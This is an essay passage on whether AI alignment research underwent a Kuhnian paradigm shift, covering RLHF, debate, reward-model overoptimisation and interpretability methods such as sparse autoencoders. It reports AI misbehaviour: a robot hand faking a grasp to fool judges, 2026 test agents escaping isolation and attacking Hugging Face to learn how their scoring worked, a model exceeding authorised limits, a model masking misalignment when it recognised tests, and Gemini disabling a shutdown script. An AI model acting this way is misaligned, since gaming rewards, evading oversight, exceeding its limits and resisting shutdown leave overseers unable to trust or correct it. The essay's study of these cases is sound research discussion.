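Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the new approach's best-known method. It is useful because people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown and colleagues tested it on simulated robots and video games.

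An agent first tries things more or less at random. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better clip in each pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give scores that predict these choices. If clips A and B have total scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

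With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the reward model predicts that the person will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. When it predicts badly, training adjusts its scores. Meanwhile, the agent learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly. The person then compares clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, which the first group never saw. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. Agents trained on human feedback beat those trained on the true reward in the driving game Enduro, but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no ready-made reward, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

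OpenAI's announcement of the work described a failure in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The human judges, who saw only the camera's view, rewarded the robot.

Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Xu Jiang and colleagues (2022) then applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers. The labelers wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The labelers also ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model. Finally, they trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly,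 which produced InstructGPT.

The labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where answers were supposed to use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

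The headline comparison was between a small model trained on both demonstrations and rankings and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 before any fine-tuning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rankings. Ngo uses the result to argue that human feedback mattered a great deal, but mistakenly describes the large model as having already had supervised fine-tuning. Models trained on both demonstrations and rankings also beat models of the same size trained on demonstrations alone, which is better evidence for RLHF. Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, told Ngo that the small model's success was probably overfitted, because it had trained against the labelers' own judgments. However, labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so particular people's tastes can't explain the whole result.

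### Scalable oversight

The robot hand in front of the camera shows the limit of RLHF, which rewards what people approve of, including mistakes they fail to notice. Researchers hoped scalable oversight would overcome this limit. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a difficult question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI assistant, and combines their answers. A new assistant learns to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats with copies of the new assistant. Ngo broadly accepts Yudkowsky's objection that iterated amplification hides the hard part of alignment in the interactions between the copies.

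Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a different method in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and criticise each other's arguments in turn, and a human judge picks a winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

Irving and colleagues drew on complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge with limited time who reads a single proof can check answers to problems in a class called NP. If the same judge hears two perfect debaters argue, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most experts believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with random pixels and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose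 the pixels to support rival answers.

Ngo says that Christiano, Irving and Leike justified RLHF as a first step towards such methods, but that the next step mostly never came. He knows of only two attempts inside OpenAI at more principled research on scalable oversight, and neither got very far. Anthropic, in his account, handed more and more of the judging to AI systems. In its Constitutional AI method, for instance, a model compares answers against written principles, replacing many of the human judgments.

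Scalable oversight survived as a line of research, but it did not replace RLHF as the standard way to train a model. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan, John Hughes, Dan Valentine and colleagues (2024), models read a story and then debated questions about it. People who had not read the story judged the debates and were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. But the experimenters knew the right answers, and had put the judges at a disadvantage by hiding the story from them. Nobody has shown that debate would work on a question whose answer no person knows.

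### Ngo's partial shift

Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI. He accepts that alignment began to change around 2015, when OpenAI was founded, and he thinks two of Christiano's main predictions have proved right. AI has improved more gradually than Yudkowsky originally expected, and it has come much closer to general intelligence without any fundamentally new idea about what intelligence is. Ngo calls the shift partial because Christiano "didn't manage to carve out a defensible research strategy".

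He blames this partly on a false choice that Christiano made between prosaic alignment and understanding intelligence. Christiano left out the possibility that people would build an AI system without relying on an understanding of intelligence, but use one to align it. Ngo now favours agent foundations for this purpose.

He also blames Christiano's decision to work at OpenAI on projects that other people supported for different reasons. Ngo thinks the series of RLHF papers differs little from what someone trying only to make AI more capable would have done. His best example is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the internet. He remembers hearing a safety argument for it, roughly that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a researcher on the team described to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". DeepMind researchers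 presented a chatbot called Sparrow as alignment work, and it later contributed to the company's Gemini models. Ngo thinks alignment research lost any clear boundary with work on making AI more capable in this way, partly because of motivated reasoning.

Christiano had defended his work on RLHF before Ngo wrote. He argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have hidden what AI systems could do, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. Irving had been more ambivalent when he explained why he left industry for a British government institute. He wrote that safety work at AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing this work were correct in many cases, but he found them uncomfortable to live with.

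Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo's essay in a comment. He wrote that he would have made the same choices as Christiano and that most of Christiano's reasons still looked sound to him, though he found the arguments about abrupt progress half-baked. He objected most to the idea that researchers should have skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, because if debate had then seemed to work, they could not have told whether the improvement came from the debate or from the human judgments. He also thought Ngo had to show that alignment work had done more harm than good, and that Ngo had barely considered the benefits.

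Ngo replied that asking whether a method works yields very little information. He wants researchers to look for surprising phenomena and explain them, and he offered Darwin staring at birds and beetles as a model. He also declined to do the accounting Marks asked for, because he doesn't think anyone can reliably judge what would have happened otherwise.

Ngo's description of the shift as "partial" conflates whether it was complete with whether the new research strategy is good, which historians of science treat as separate questions. In Kuhn's account, a field can go through a complete paradigm shift and still adopt a bad strategy. Ngo's criticism of the strategy, if right, is a reason to regret the shift but doesn't show that it was incomplete.

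### The five tests

The experimental school earns a partial pass here because it solved a problem that its rivals recognised, though not the one they cared about most. Researchers at MIRI had also asked how a machine could learn a goal that nobody can write down, and RLHF gives a workable answer for tasks that people can judge. Commenters under Ngo's essay recalled that Yudkowsky had praised a 2020 paper on training models to summarise text. Its researchers had found that, past some point, pushing the model harder towards high scores made people like its summaries less. Yudkowsky said he was happy that they had foreseen this breakdown and measured it. He was an opponent recognising the school's work, but he admired it for measuring the method's limits. Neither the summaries nor InstructGPT addressed MIRI's main problem, which was a machine more capable than its judges.

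RLHF clearly passes the test about exemplars, because researchers applied the 2017 solution to situations it did not cover and each time had to work out what to change. When they moved it from robots to text, where a model can learn to produce gibberish that scores well, they added a penalty for departing too far from the original model. Teams at DeepMind and Anthropic built their own versions, and others found ways to do without a separate reward model.

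The field's standards have changed a lot. In 2015 MIRI's researchers considered it a virtue to simplify a problem by studying an imaginary agent. In 2021 Anthropic's researchers wrote that when it is possible to address a problem directly, "one needs a good excuse for not doing so". By this standard, researchers need an excuse for studying an imaginary agent instead. Marks's demand for simple comparisons comes from the newer standard, and Ngo rejects that demand. Most of the field's work now follows the newer standard, but it isn't generally accepted, since these two experienced researchers still disagree about what a good answer looks like.

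Evidence that people changed sides is thin, with only a few conversions in each direction, so the field doesn't pass this test. Christiano had worked on several agent-foundations papers before he turned to prosaic AI. Leike wrote a mathematical paper with two MIRI researchers in 2016 and helped to develop RLHF a year later. But Yudkowsky and Soares never joined the new school, and by 2024 MIRI had shifted its main effort to policy and public communication. Ngo moved the other way, towards agent foundations. Most of the new school's strength seems to have come from newcomers, which is weak evidence of a paradigm shift because the field has grown so fast.

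The supply of puzzles is the school's greatest strength. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) turned the breakdown that Yudkowsky had noticed into a quantitative law in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised answers against the small ones. When they simply picked the best-scoring of many answers, true quality followed the formula

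R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Quality rises until d = α/2β and falls after that. The constants change smoothly with the size of the small reward model, so researchers can predict roughly how much optimisation a larger one will stand. This is normal science of the kind that Coulomb did.

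The school passes this test, though its most tractable puzzles are often also commercially useful. Ngo expects most work on scalable oversight to produce good training data for current models but no reliable way to supervise much more capable ones. If he is right, researchers could keep solving puzzles for years without making those more capable models safe.

### Whose paradigm is it?

The experimental school took most of its methods from machine learning. Its formula for predicting preferences was published in 1952 by two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Its training algorithms also came from outside alignment, as did the practices of comparing a new method with a simple baseline and reporting scores on standard tests.

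*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a forum post about Ngo's recent writing, quotes his view that he and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made a significant mistake by pushing alignment researchers to engage with the "ML ontology", the basic concepts of machine learning. The post responds that new concepts rarely displace old ones without experimental results, and that alignment had none when its arguments first appeared. This seems historically accurate, and it helps explain why researchers borrowed so much from machine learning.

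Mainstream machine learning also absorbed a technique from alignment research. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said of Sparrow that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot," and RLHF became routine for people with no particular interest in alignment. A commenter under Ngo's essay described the effect on measurement: their team had tested a range of safety benchmarks, and about half, including those for alignment with human preferences, closely tracked a model's general capability. A field that measures its success with such benchmarks has trouble showing that it studies something distinct from capability.

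An alignment researcher at an AI company and a colleague who trains its products would both have learned from the same exemplar, InstructGPT. This suggests that alignment researchers mostly work within the paradigm of machine learning, to which they contributed one important exemplar. The clearest exception is the problem of how a judge can oversee a system stronger than itself, which most machine learning researchers had no reason to raise.

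### Anomalies in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

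Two months later OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Neither event is likely to be an anomaly in Kuhn's sense, because researchers in both schools had expected trouble of this kind. Amodei and colleagues warned of reward hacking in 2016. MIRI's researchers had long predicted that capable agents would pursue their goals in unwelcome ways, and the forum post on Ngo's work treats earlier cases of reward hacking as a victory for their theory. An event that both schools can claim as confirmation gives researchers little reason to switch schools. The attack was also partly a failure of computer security, which OpenAI could fix without changing anyone's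 ideas about alignment. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found the problem before release, as they were meant to.

The experimental school works on the assumption that researchers can align each generation of models well enough to learn from it and use its help in aligning the next, which is roughly how Marks described his preferred plan. Hundreds of agents attacking another company during a test counts against that assumption, although one bad generation does not refute it. Newton's followers tolerated their error about the moon, but they had time to wait for a correction, and AI safety researchers may not.

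Some leading figures have become less confident, notably Christiano, who made the case for prosaic alignment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026), he wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He subjectively estimated that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He explained that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, and that recent incidents suggested the danger of doing so was no longer only theoretical. He was not replying to Ngo, and he still thought developers could do a great deal to improve their safety measures.

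Irving had already changed direction. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, he and researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, announced a new research organisation called Sequent. Their announcement has a heading that reads "Alignment is not on track", although the text beneath it says only that whether it is on track is unclear. They argue that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that these are unlikely to give good grounds for confidence before a company trains a superintelligent system.

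Sequent's founders want theory that explains when good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations nobody can test. For debate, this might be a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. They hope to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't expect a proof for real neural networks. They also have to find out whether training can reach the safe outcomes the theory of debate describes.

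Ngo says Christiano's framework left out this combination, in which researchers use a deeper theory to align systems that companies build by ordinary means. The renewed interest in foundations fits Kuhn's picture of a crisis. But Sequent had no achievement to win people over when it began, and its founders wrote that they knew of no single approach that was highly likely to succeed.

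## Interpretability as a test of the criteria

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. They are a much smaller group than alignment researchers as a whole, and have argued openly about whether they have a paradigm. The field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind.

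In June 2025 Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, published a forum post titled *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. He argued that interpretability had inherited a paradigm from neuroscience and then gone through two smaller paradigms, which he called waves. He thought the second wave had recently entered a crisis and that a third might be near. He called the post "vague and handwavy" but believed it was broadly right.

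### An inherited paradigm

Sharkey starts from the claim that interpretability took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, which explains minds through networks of simple units. Neuroscientists already believed that networks represent things, that one representation can be spread over many neurons, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones.

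The methods are also similar. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what particular neurons do by finding what excited them most, and interpretability researchers search datasets for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron. Neuroscientists burn or cool part of a brain to see what stops working, and interpretability researchers switch off part of a network for the same reason. The two fields also treat similar findings as worth publishing, such as the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" that neuroscientists reported in 2005 and the "Donald Trump neuron" that interpretability researchers reported in 2021.

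A commenter with a neuroscience background thought some of these parallels were superficial, because many of the ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI were less separate, and because scientists in almost every field turn part of a system up or down to see what happens. Another commenter complained that Sharkey had ignored researchers in explainable AI, who had discussed many of the same problems. These objections weaken Sharkey's account of where the ideas came from more than his claim that interpretability researchers had a paradigm, since a group can share a paradigm whatever its origin.

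### Features and circuits

Sharkey's first wave ran from about 2012 to 2021. At the start, some deep learning researchers doubted that anyone would find intelligible structure inside a neural network, so finding any was a contribution. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, for example, made pictures of what the middle layers of an image classifier responded to. By 2020 Chris Olah and his colleagues were describing networks in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a circuit is a group of features connected by the network's weights. A circuit might combine detectors for wheels and windows into a detector for cars.

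The anomaly was that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If one neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, nobody can explain the network by giving each neuron a single label. Researchers had noticed such neurons in deep networks by 2016, and Olah stressed the difficulty in 2018. Sharkey finds it odd that polysemantic neurons caused so much trouble, because neuroscientists had been reporting similar ones since perhaps 1998.

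### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations (the values its neurons take) instead of its own neuron.

Suppose a network has two neurons and three features, A, B and C. It could give them the directions (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. Both neurons then respond to more than one feature. To read a feature, the network measures how far the activation points in that feature's direction. If only A is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −1/2 for B and C, and the network can treat negative readings as zero. If A and B are both active with strength 1, they interfere and each reads only 1/2. But if each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others,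 two or more will coincide on only about one in a hundred of the inputs where any is active, so the network can represent the extra feature with only occasional errors.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small artificial networks in 2022, and Sharkey dates the second wave from their paper. Researchers soon settled on the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a way to recover the features. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation, x, as a combination of a few directions from a long list. In a simple version, training minimises

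L = |x − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where dᵢ is a direction on the list and fᵢ, which cannot be negative, is how strongly it is active. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most of the fᵢ are zero for any given input. Researchers call each entry on the list a latent, and they hoped that each latent would match one feature. Neuroscientists had been using sparse coding, the idea behind the method, since 1996.

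SAEs produced plenty of normal science. One early puzzle was shrinkage, in which the penalty on activity makes the SAE underestimate how active a feature is. If a feature has true strength a and a direction of length 1, training minimises (a − f)² + λf, where f is the SAE's estimate, which gives f = a − λ/2. With a = 3 and λ = 1, the estimate is 2.5. Several groups designed SAEs to correct such errors. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than earlier training methods gave. DeepMind's interpretability team had described scaling up SAEs and studying them further as its two main goals.

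Other anomalies were harder to remove. A small SAE misses features, but a larger one may split a feature into several narrower latents. A latent for words that begin with S may fail to respond to one such word because a latent specific to that word already carries the information. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to form a circle rather than lie along a single direction. According to Sharkey, researchers also lacked a satisfactory definition of a feature.

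### The results behind the crisis

Sharkey considers a 2025 study from Google DeepMind the decisive blow. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help with a task that people cared about for other reasons. The task was detecting harmful user requests to the language model Gemma 2, including those with text added to get round the model's safety training.

They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. They used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 further examples of the same kind, and 3,850 from different datasets with some new disguises. They expected the linear probe to do better on familiar examples, and a classifier using only a few SAE latents to do better on unfamiliar ones because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

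The result was the opposite. On the unfamiliar examples, the linear probe scored 0.999, where 1 means it always ranks a harmful request above a harmless one. Classifiers using a single latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, they fitted it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAEs' reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests the SAEs had lost relevant information.

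Smith and colleagues said they were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should win such a test, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAEs had also helped them clean the data. One useful latent seemed to detect question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental clues, which helped the linear probe.

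They would not have changed direction because of this experiment alone, but other groups were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with other methods on a wide variety of datasets. SAEs at first looked promising for spotting poor data and misleading correlations, but simple methods did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that this happened repeatedly: promising results "initially tricked" the researchers, and the advantage disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative. The result is more convincing because they had wanted SAEs to win.

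A later result raises doubts about the measure that SAE researchers had been trying to improve. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Real models may differ from this artificial data, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the true features.

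Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, where researchers don't yet know what to look for and cannot train an ordinary probe. Sharkey also said that some researchers did not feel there was a crisis and that good work was continuing.

### Parameter decomposition

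Sharkey hoped that a third wave might develop from parameter decomposition, an approach he had helped to create. SAEs break up a network's activations, which change with every input. Parameter decomposition breaks up its parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. Researchers write the network's full list of parameters, θ, as a sum,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

and look for components that each carry out one mechanism. If P₁ stores the fact that the sky is blue, they should be able to remove it without changing the output on any input where that fact is irrelevant. The components must add up to the original network, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

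This lets Sharkey define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. He also expects it to reduce splitting, because the components must add up to the original parameters, which limits how finely researchers can divide them. An SAE has no such limit on its number of latents.

Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, replied that this did not sound very different from the second wave. He rewrote part of Sharkey's argument as a case for a new paradigm called "Activation Decomposition", which was more or less what people were already doing. Another commenter asked what would happen if researchers could explain many small components but not a large remaining one. The components would add up correctly, but much of the network would still be unexplained.

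Sharkey replied to Shai that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm. He had said in the post that the method was not yet scalable or robust enough to show that it solved the anomalies in practice. By the test about recognised problems, the method then had only a promising theory.

### Whether a bad paradigm counts

Daniel Tan argued in 2024 that interpretability lacked good paradigms. He wanted a paradigm to be well supported, to apply to many cases, and to give later researchers something to build on. He thought highly of a mathematical description of the transformer (the design behind most language models), but considered it too low-level to answer questions such as whether a model has goals. He found superposition plausible and fruitful but not well established, because it is one possible explanation of the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe. He also worried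 that an SAE might simply sort data into clusters. Given data about animals, it might find a meaningful-looking latent for each species but miss underlying variables such as leg length.

TsviBT, commenting under Sharkey's post, accepted for the sake of argument that "pre-paradigmatic" was the wrong word, but asked what should replace it, because people needed a term for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter. Tan suggested saying that interpretability "lacks good paradigms". TsviBT wanted an adjective, because a name would help people recognise such fields and discuss how to work in them. Tan did not see what an adjective would add.

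Interpretability shows how the two descriptions differ. In 2024 many interpretability groups trained SAEs, tried to improve the same scores and worked on one another's anomalies, unlike the schools of a pre-paradigmatic field. They had a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, even if it was a poor one, just as chemists who believed in phlogiston did. Applying TsviBT's term requires judging which parts of the field matter, so two people could agree about what researchers do and still disagree about whether the term applies.

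Shai wondered whether any of this should affect what an ordinary researcher does, and Sharkey doubted that it was very relevant. It may matter a little, because someone working in a failing paradigm can start from its known anomalies, as Sharkey did when he designed parameter decomposition. But in a field with no shared paradigm, researchers don't agree on which results are anomalous.

### The pragmatic turn

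The Google DeepMind team made a larger change in December 2025, when it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up reverse-engineering whole networks as its main aim. Its researchers would instead choose a problem that mattered for safety, find a measurable task that stood in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They reported that they had learned little from months of improving SAE reconstruction scores, because nobody knew what a better score meant in practice. Wiblin wrote that Nanda now thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

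Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8 per cent of cases. SAEs did no better here than this simpler method.

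The pragmatic approach sometimes doesn't involve looking inside the model. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. The team acknowledged that its new programme was broader than mechanistic interpretability and did not think the name mattered.

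*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, objects that understanding a model and improving a safety score are separate achievements. A researcher who studies a model's internals has to do more work than one who only changes the prompt. If both have to compete on the same score, the projects that raise it will survive, whether or not they teach anyone about the model. The post's example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The descriptions may be useful, but the method's inventors conceded that they can include information that isn't in the activations.

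Richard Ngo made a related objection in reply to the DeepMind team. He thought researchers could rarely say in advance how an important discovery would be useful, and asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so.

The DeepMind team had anticipated some of this. It allowed a project to count as successful if researchers used their explanation to make a prediction that could have turned out wrong, which is a test of understanding. It also wanted some people to keep doing curiosity-driven work, though it thought too many researchers were already drawn to it by taste. This answers the claim that the two aims cannot coexist, but it doesn't show that they will, especially in a team that tries to learn within two weeks whether a direction is promising. The blog post's claim about which projects will survive is a prediction, and the post includes no count of the projects that teams have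 dropped.

### The J-space

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an ambitious attempt to understand how a model thinks. They introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding concepts that a model could put into words.

At each piece of text, or token, a language model carries a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. The researchers measured how a tiny change to this list at a middle layer would alter the list at the final layer, for the current token and later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

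J = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)], with t′ ≥ t

Here h is the list of numbers, t and t′ are positions in the text, and E means the average. Multiplying a middle-layer list by J gives an estimate of its effect on the final layer. The model's own last step then turns that estimate into a ranked list of words. The J-space is the researchers' name for the set of activations they could build from a few of these word directions.

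When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. In another experiment, they swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. They compared the J-space to the global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory makes a small part of the brain's information available to many processes at once.

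They also predicted from this comparison that if a model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to say something when interrupted should change its behaviour when nobody interrupts. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations too, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new representations. This prediction does better by Lakatos's standard, and by that of Tan, who had complained that researchers mostly used ideas about linear features to explain results afterwards.

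Anthropic invited outsiders to assess the work and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Nanda wrote that his team had reproduced the central results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He was convinced that models have a kind of working memory and that the lens gives some access to it. He was only somewhat persuaded that the lens would be useful in safety checks, where he expected it to miss things and raise false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that the lens only roughly captures this structure and, in its basic form, finds only concepts that match a single token.

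This work closely fits Sharkey's account of an inherited paradigm. Its main idea comes from a theory in neuroscience, and two of the neuroscientists who developed that theory, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, suggested experiments borrowed from research on human perception. It also keeps the second wave's picture of activations as sparse combinations of directions and doesn't involve parameter decomposition, so it looks more like progress within that wave than the start of a third. According to Liang (2026), who presented the paper to a reading group, one of its co-authors is Subhash Kantamneni, the lead author of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, so he криticised SAEs but kept looking for meaningful directions in activations.

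Gurnee and colleagues show that work aimed at understanding can still do well, but this is weak evidence against the blog post's prediction, because the group that led the work was not following the rule the post criticises. The DeepMind team reported that this group, Jack Lindsey's at Anthropic, uses measurable tasks mainly to check results at the end.

### The tests at different scales

Within interpretability, the change from neurons to SAE latents passes most of the five tests. Researchers had already recognised polysemantic neurons as a serious problem. SAEs became an exemplar that other groups copied and extended, and an interpretable latent replaced an interpretable neuron as the standard kind of finding. Established researchers such as Olah took part, though there was no strong rival school for them to leave. SAEs also supplied puzzles for years, but researchers could solve them and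 raise their scores without learning whether they had found anything real, so the puzzle test would have given a misleadingly good result in 2024.

The pragmatic turn is harder to classify. Experienced researchers changed their minds in public, but they left SAEs without adopting a new exemplar, which seems to break Kuhn's rule that scientists abandon a paradigm only when they have a replacement. The rule could still hold if we count the ordinary standards of machine learning, measurable tasks and comparisons with simple methods, as the replacement.

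Whether there was a paradigm shift also depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. To a neuroscientist, the second wave was mostly interpretability researchers catching up with sparse coding and neurons that respond to many things. Sharkey conceded that interpretability could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as part of machine learning, where its researchers were still trying to win acceptance for their facts and methods. Since Kuhn allowed for very small revolutions, the change that began in 2022 can count as a paradigm shift among interpretability researchers, though it was not one for alignment as a whole, because people working on RLHF or agent foundations could carry on with the same problems and methods.

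## Why impressive results are not always taken up

A result is impressive if researchers from rival schools agree that it solved something hard, and adopted if they change their own work because of it. Forum writers sometimes call adoption "memetic success". People who ask why alignment has no new paradigm often confuse adoption with merit.

RLHF impressed at least some of its opponents and became widely used. Sparse autoencoders spread through interpretability before anyone had shown that they beat simpler methods at a task outsiders cared about. A few outsiders admired logical induction, a theory of reasoning that MIRI published in 2016, but hardly anyone outside MIRI's own school changed the direction of their research because of it.

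### Solving problems or explaining ideas

In 2021 John Wentworth wrote a guide for newcomers, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He warned that the field has no shared "frames", meaning the basic concepts people use to pose a problem, so newcomers would have to "spend a lot of effort explaining" their own "frames, tools, agenda, and strategy". He considered such discussion a necessary step towards a paradigm, and thought it would also help newcomers win grants and get useful comments. He quoted Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and wrote as much to argue with other schools as to describe nature.

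Thomas Kwa, another AI safety researcher, thinks this kind of advice misreads Kuhn. In a short forum post, he argued that researchers get a paradigm when somebody produces work that nearly everyone finds impressive, not by explaining their frames to one another until they all agree on some weighted average. In his view, researchers should talk to other schools mainly to learn which problems those schools consider important, then solve those problems using their own frames. He gave five examples of people whose problems would be worth solving, all with very different approaches, including Soares, Christiano and David Bau, a professor who studies the internals of neural networks. He later added that researchers must develop their frames before they can solve anything with them.

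The passage that Wentworth quoted does little to support him. In it, Kuhn describes what writers on optics felt forced to do, but he doesn't claim that their arguments with other schools produced the paradigm. In *The Route to Normal Science*, he says that early disagreements usually end when one of the schools triumphs. He also points out that scientists who share a paradigm no longer have to justify every concept they use, because they can leave that to textbook writers and address short articles to colleagues. Scientists without a paradigm have to write the long explanations that Wentworth recommends, but nothing in Kuhn suggests that writing them is enough to produce a paradigm.

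But Kwa also claims more than Kuhn does when he writes that impressive research proves some aspect of a researcher's frames correct. Kuhn (1962) thought that debates between paradigms are circular, because each group uses its own paradigm to argue for that paradigm. A good demonstration shows outsiders what their work would be like if they adopted the paradigm. This can be extremely persuasive, but it cannot compel anyone who refuses to "step into the circle". Kuhn also held that scientists who give up a paradigm have compared it with a rival as well as with nature, which they can hardly do unless someone has explained the rival to them.

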